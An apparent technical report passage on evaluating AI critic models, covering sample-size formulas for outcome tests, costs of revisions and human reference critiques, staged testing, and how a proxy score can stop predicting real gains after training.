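Outcome tests usually need more drafts because a better critic's lead is smaller in outcomes than in error detection. Suppose one critic finds the error in 50% of wrong drafts and another finds it in 60%. If half the drafts are wrong and the reviser repairs 40% of the errors that a critic finds, the ten-point lead in finding errors becomes a two-point lead in accuracy (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4).

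If each critic reviews a separate sample, the number of drafts needed per critic is approximately:

drafts = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and δ is the gap between them. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size (its power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. Detecting the rise from 50% to 60% in errors found takes about 385 wrong drafts per critic. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 drafts per critic.

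Giving both critics the same drafts reduces this number, because drafts that are equally hard for both no longer add noise. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the drafts on which the two results differ. If d is the share of such drafts:

drafts = 7.85 × d / δ²

If the results differ on 10% of drafts, the evaluator needs about 1,960 shared drafts to detect the two-point gap. The better critic would get the better result on about 118 of them, and the other critic on about 78.

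That 10% may be too low. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' results is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the results differ on about a quarter of items, which raises the requirement to 4,900 shared drafts. Wang's models answered questions rather than wrote critiques, so an evaluator should estimate d in a small pilot. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates sample sizes for separate and linked results.

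### Repeated revisions and several revisers

Some of the differences between two critics' results come from luck in the revisions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates this luck from lasting differences. Adapted to critiques, it is:

drafts = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

K is the number of revisions per critique, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the results vary by chance when the reviser repeats a revision with each critic's advice. ω² measures how much the critics' true difference varies from draft to draft, which repetition can't reduce. Suppose ω² is 0.05 and the other two are 0.10 each, which add up to the 0.25 from Wang's rule when K is 1:

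| Revisions per critique | Shared drafts needed | Total revisions | Cost of critiques and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,906 | 9,812 | $285 |
| 2 | 2,943 | 11,772 | $288 |
| 4 | 1,962 | 15,696 | $349 |
| 10 | 1,374 | 27,480 | $574 |

Revising each draft a second time adds almost no work overall and reduces the number of drafts needed by nearly 2,000, which helps when drafts with reliable answer keys are scarce. But even with unlimited revisions of each draft, the test would still need about 980 drafts.

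Wang found that chance variation in models' answers is usually larger than the variation between questions, so averaging over repeated answers often helps a lot. On a set of 164 programming problems, a gap typically had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant with separate samples, 8 points with paired results, and 2 to 4 points with paired results averaged over repeated answers.

The evaluator should average the results from each draft's revisions before calculating the standard error, because four revisions of one draft are not independent. Miller describes a similar mistake in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where treating the questions as independent made the standard error look about a third of its true size.

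Using several revisers multiplies the number of calls again. With 1,960 drafts, two critics, three revisers and four revisions per critique, the test needs 47,040 revisions, and a no-critique control adds 23,520. If a judge checks every revision, the whole test takes 145,040 calls, including the calls that write the critiques. It would cost about $2,060 with Sol and $8,230 with Astra.

### What references cost

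Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write a reference answer to a business question, but less than five minutes to critique existing answers. They collected 3,853 critiques at $1.50 each from 411 professionals in 21 days, but almost a third of the suggested improvements were blank or no more than five words long.

Critiques of technical work take longer, typically fifty minutes each for McAleese and colleagues' contractors. At $40 an hour, 1,000 critiques would cost about $33,000, over 1,600 times the $20 it would cost to have Sol revise 1,000 short drafts.

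References become cheaper with reuse. Once those 1,000 critiques exist, a judge can score each new critic against them for $11, and if 100 critics use them, each one's share of the original cost is $333. But a reference critique describes the faults of one draft, so experts have to write new critiques when a newer model makes different mistakes on the same task. An answer key or a set of tests works for any draft of the same task, though a new task needs a new checker as well as new references.

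Experts' votes on which version is better may be enough if the only aim is a better revision. In Ling and colleagues' trial, people rated the original briefs 6.87 out of 10 on average, revisions based on experts' critiques 7.33, and revisions based only on experts' votes 7.29. The published statistics imply that the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.3 points or more, so written critiques may still have had a small advantage. Votes can't replace critiques as references, though, because they don't identify any faults.

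The cost of human critiques also limits how developers train reward models. Li and colleagues had human critiques for only 12,000 of EnGRICH's 60,000 preference pairs. Critiques for the other 48,000 would cost $72,000 at $1.50 each and take 40,000 hours at fifty minutes each. The researchers instead relied on EnGRICH's helper models and trained on 32 GPUs.

Even without human critics, checking reasons during training can be expensive. Eight attempts at each of 60,000 pairs would require 480,000 judgements, which would cost $5,280 with Sol and $21,120 with Astra at the token counts above. Lai and colleagues called Gemini-3-Pro, their preferred judge, "prohibitively expensive" for this job and replaced it with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model they could run themselves. Of the four open models they tried, it agreed most closely with Gemini, with F1 scores of 84 to 91 out of 100.

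The highest of those scores is less impressive than it looks because it comes from RewardBench 2, where Gemini had accepted the reasons behind about 80% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts. If the judges were tested on a similar mix, one that approved everything would score 89. On the other two test sets, Gemini rejected more of Qwen3-14B's reasons, and a judge that approved everything would score about 75 and 77, so GPT-OSS-120B's scores of 84 are better evidence that it can do the job.

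### Spending in stages

An evaluator with many critics can use the cheap score on all of them and run the expensive tests only on the most promising. Suppose a developer has twenty critics and already has references for 1,000 drafts. Writing the critiques and scoring them with a judge would cost $400.

The developer then runs revision tests on the five highest scorers and on three others chosen at random. This stage would cost about $1,540 with 1,960 fresh drafts, one reviser, four revisions per critique, a no-critique control and a program as checker. Including the random three shows whether selecting by the cheap score excludes useful critics. It also makes the relationship between the two scores easier to measure, because the five highest scorers may have almost identical cheap scores.

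Two finalists go on to the test closest to their intended use. If the critics will advise people, a trial like Ling and colleagues' would cost about $1,500. If they are reward models, training three policies with each would cost $9,216 in total, compared with $92,160 for all twenty.

Each stage needs fresh drafts because the winner of a twenty-way comparison probably won partly by luck. The evaluator should also adjust for the number of comparisons. The library in *evalci* adjusts for every pair of models it compares, including pairs the evaluator might leave out of the report.

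The first stage should measure as much of the critique as the budget allows. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, accuracy predicted the quality of trained policies better when it counted only correct verdicts with sound reasons than when it counted all correct verdicts. Checking only verdicts could therefore send the wrong reward models to the final stage.

### When the cheap score stops predicting

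A cheap score that once predicted the expensive one may stop doing so after developers train on it. Suppose a developer measures six critics' key-point scores out of 100 and their attributable gains in accuracy, trains all six to raise their key-point scores, and measures them again:

| Critic | Score before training | Gain before training | Score after training | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
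| 1 | 40 | 2 | 70 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 3 | 72 | 4 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 74 | 7 |
| 4 | 55 | 4 | 76 | 3 |
| 5 | 60 | 7 | 78 | 6 |
| 6 | 65 | 6 | 80 | 5 |
| Average | 52.5 | 4.5 | 75 | 5.0 |

The correlation between the key-point score and gain is 0.89 before training and 0.08 after training, so after training the score is nearly useless for choosing among the six critics.

The weaker correlation isn't conclusive by itself, because the scores now cover ten points instead of twenty-five, and a narrower range makes any correlation harder to see. The size of the gains is better evidence. A straight line through the first set of results predicts an average gain of 8.5 points at a score of 75, but the actual average gain is 5.0. With 1,960 drafts and four revisions per critique, each gain has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

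Lai and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone. Its label accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose slightly, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with it was still slightly better, so the worse reasons justified checking but did not prove harm.

The developer should therefore repeat the revision test after each substantial round of training, and whenever the reviser or the kind of task changes. At the prices above, retesting all six critics would cost about $1,200. If the gains no longer track the key-point score, the developer can return to an earlier version of the critic or change the score before training further.
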